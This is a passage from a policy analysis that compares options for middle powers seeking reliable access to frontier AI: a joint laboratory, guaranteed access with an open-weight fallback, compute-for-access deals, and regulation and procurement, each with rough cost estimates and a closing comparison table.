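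Washington could also refuse to sell the project what it needs. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said the laboratory could hardly start without American advanced chips and coding agents. The coalition could respond by threatening to restrict supplies that the American chip industry uses, such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. The threat would be far more credible with Japan and South Korea in the coalition.

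Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. Finance ministries would have to pay for an unproven laboratory with no clear customers, and he thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone and doubts that any coalition could approach that sum. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth as much, though it would not have to serve billions of customers.

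Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a cheaper version, a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, warns that an all-or-nothing plan may lead governments to do nothing, and argues that allies should take a smaller step first.

Leicht objects that a deliberate follower must either work independently, spending almost as much as a leader on a worse model, or copy the leaders, which depends on them letting outsiders see their work. The earlier formula for followers suggests that the first objection depends on how far behind the follower stays. Staying four months behind would take about half of a leader's training budget, but staying a year behind would take only a seventh to a tenth. A shared model a year behind is therefore much more affordable than Leicht's project, though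 it would not help a country that needs a frontier model.

Governments have already funded narrower joint projects. EuroHPC's machines include Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 AI chips, and the planned gigafactories would extend this approach. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. These projects share hardware among many users, but a frontier laboratory would need most of a very large cluster for itself.

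### Guaranteed access with a fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries should stop trying to own frontier AI and instead make sure that losing access to it would never leave them helpless. They recommend several layers of protection, which a country can buy separately.

| What a country buys | Indicative cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines to run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier cutting off access |
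| Control over national data and legal powers to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national needs | Less than $10 million per model | Neglect of local languages and industries |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI well |

A country that spent $300 million on machines and $50 million a year on testing and staff would spend $500 million over four years. That is a thousandth of the cost of Leicht's joint project, so 20 countries could do this for 2% of its cost together. Both figures are rough, but the gap is too large for the uncertainty to matter much.

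Organisations that plan to fall back on an open-weight model need the hardware to run it in place before a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers and one open-weight fallback, to store the fallback's weights locally, and to practise switching security-critical work to it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3, so a ministry that had stored the weights but had no suitable cluster would be unable to use the model.

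Woodward and Rogoyski prefer that the two suppliers come from different producer countries. At present that means one American and one Chinese company, which few advocates of Western-aligned AI would accept for sensitive work. The earlier calculation showed that a second American supplier adds little protection against an order from Washington.

Governments can reduce that risk by negotiating. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists four approaches: specialisation, shared sovereignty, hedging between suppliers and alignment with a superpower. It describes alignment as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It therefore recommends written terms and a way out, which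 it calls "informed dependence".

Leicht proposes a more commercial arrangement, which he calls compute-for-access. A country would let an American developer build a large data centre on its territory, and the developer would promise the country's customers the same models American customers get. With billions of dollars at stake abroad, the developer would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington against restrictions.

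This works only for countries that can build quickly. Leicht thinks a developer would be interested in a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the time it takes to get a data centre running affects its returns more than energy prices or taxes do. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Countries with slow planning systems and crowded electricity grids therefore have little to trade.

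Britain's experience also shows that such arrangements can be fragile. Leicht says that American officials brought food standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain, and that OpenAI then backed away from its British Stargate plans, citing copyright and energy prices. He concludes that contracts with companies are safer than agreements with Washington. But OpenAI is also a company, and its retreat suggests that such contracts need to include penalties.

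Equal access would also have done little in June 2026, when Americans lost Fable too. Mythos did return to American organisations first, but Leicht accepts that a data-centre deal gives much less leverage over restricted models like it. He expects allies to need common security standards, including limits on ties to China, for access to those models. The guarantee therefore protects ordinary business use better than access to the models that a defence ministry wants most.

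### Rules and purchasing

Governments can also try to influence foreign developers by setting terms for market access and government purchases. Schwab and colleagues examined how 19 countries and the EU had used the law for this by 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions address at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

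The binding rules rarely apply to the companies that build the models. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study requires model developers to test their models, and none has a binding rule in force requiring them to report serious AI incidents. South Korea comes closest to the EU. Its law places obligations on developers above a threshold of training computation, but it creates no channel for reporting incidents.

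Bans have a similar weakness. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 prohibit a use of AI, 24 prohibit a capability and 13 prohibit a harmful outcome. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody breaks it. Only about a fifth of the capability bans are binding, and more than half of all the bans do not specify how to detect a breach. The study leaves out defence and national security, where stricter rules may exist.

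In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers should largely give up trying to control frontier development in this way. He says foreign regulation worked best when few politicians were paying attention. Governments now treat AI as a strategic industry, so a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US administration to retaliate. He adds that such rules make Americans see AI safety as a foreign imposition and use up political influence that middle powers need for their own interests.

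He would rather see them prepare for misuse, protect workers and stay economically strong as AI spreads. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht is equally critical of most attempts to build sovereign models, but he qualified this view after the June order. He concedes in *The Moonshot* that sceptics like him dismissed the idea too readily, and that a frontier project could become the only option if access to American AI proves unreliable. He now objects mainly to programmes that promise sovereignty without paying for it.

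The study of 20 jurisdictions supports only part of his case against regulation. It shows that most middle powers have not tried to impose binding rules on frontier developers, which is different from trying and failing. The EU has tried, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it will use them against an American company.

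Schwab and colleagues also describe a disagreement about how much EU rules affect people outside the EU. A company can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to its European customers, in which case people elsewhere gain little. But if the rules require changes to the model itself, a separate European version may cost too much to make, so the company would sell the safer model everywhere.

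Purchasing avoids some of these problems because a government can set conditions in a contract without a new law. Japan's procurement guideline covers incident reporting by suppliers as well as public bodies. Governments could also ask for notice before a service ends and help switching to another. The US government already protects itself in this way. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of important systems. But a smaller buyer has less leverage, and a supplier must obey an export order whatever its contract says.

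### The five options compared

The table judges each option from the position of a middle power, compared with the situation in late 2026.

| Option | Frontier training efforts | Concentration of power | Exposure to a cut-off | Safety coordination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many national developers | No change while they trail; several more if they catch up | Lower only if they catch up | Lower for models, but chips remain a weakness | Harder if they catch up | Potentially hundreds of billions of dollars each at the frontier; far less for followers |
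| One Western project | One in the West, plus China's | Much higher | Very high for countries without a share of control | Easier within the West; unclear with China | No agreed estimate, but less duplication |
| Joint middle-power project | One more if it succeeds | Lower between countries | High during construction, lower afterwards | Somewhat harder | About $500 billion over four years |
| Guaranteed access with a fallback | No change | Little change, or slightly higher | Moderate, with a weaker model in reserve | Little change | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per country |
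| Rules and purchasing | No change | Slightly lower if enforced | Little change | Easier if rules bind every developer | Low for governments, apart from possible retaliation |

People disagree most about how a single Western project would affect safety coordination. The US government could negotiate with China on behalf of all frontier AI developers in the West, which would make an agreement simpler to reach and monitor. But if it had created the project to beat China, the Chinese government would have good reason to doubt any promise to slow down. People who think Western companies are the main source of racing will rate a single project much more highly than people who worry mostly about China.

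A joint middle-power project also divides people who care about safety. Leicht reports that safety advocates have hesitated to support European frontier development because it could add another competitor to the race. That concern is reasonable if the project succeeds, since it would aim to match the leaders. But it would add only one competitor, while successful national programmes would add several, and a coalition could put its laboratory under a single set of safety rules. The joint project is also the cheaper route to a frontier model outside the United States and China, since five separate developers with even half of Leicht's budget each would cost $1.25 trillion.

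A joint laboratory's effect on power depends on who controls it. Shared ownership would make it difficult for one government to use the laboratory against its own citizens or its partners. But the laboratory would have enormous computing power, close links to security services and few domestic rivals, so it would also need the checks that Forethought wants for a single American project.

Guaranteed access does the least of the three options to reduce concentration. Under compute-for-access, allied countries would supply more computing capacity to the companies that already lead, which could strengthen them. The guarantee can make a cut-off less likely but can't rule it out, so a stored model serves as a fallback to limit the damage. In a long conflict, the guarantee might fail and the stored model would become outdated, leaving the country dependent on whatever others still chose to publish.

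Governments can combine several of these options. Domestic data centres, testing teams and careful contracts would be useful whether or not a country later joined a larger project. But governments may not learn that access agreements have failed until a joint laboratory has become much more expensive. If Leicht is right about the price of delay, spending two years testing the cheaper strategy would add at least $400 billion to the cost of a joint laboratory.
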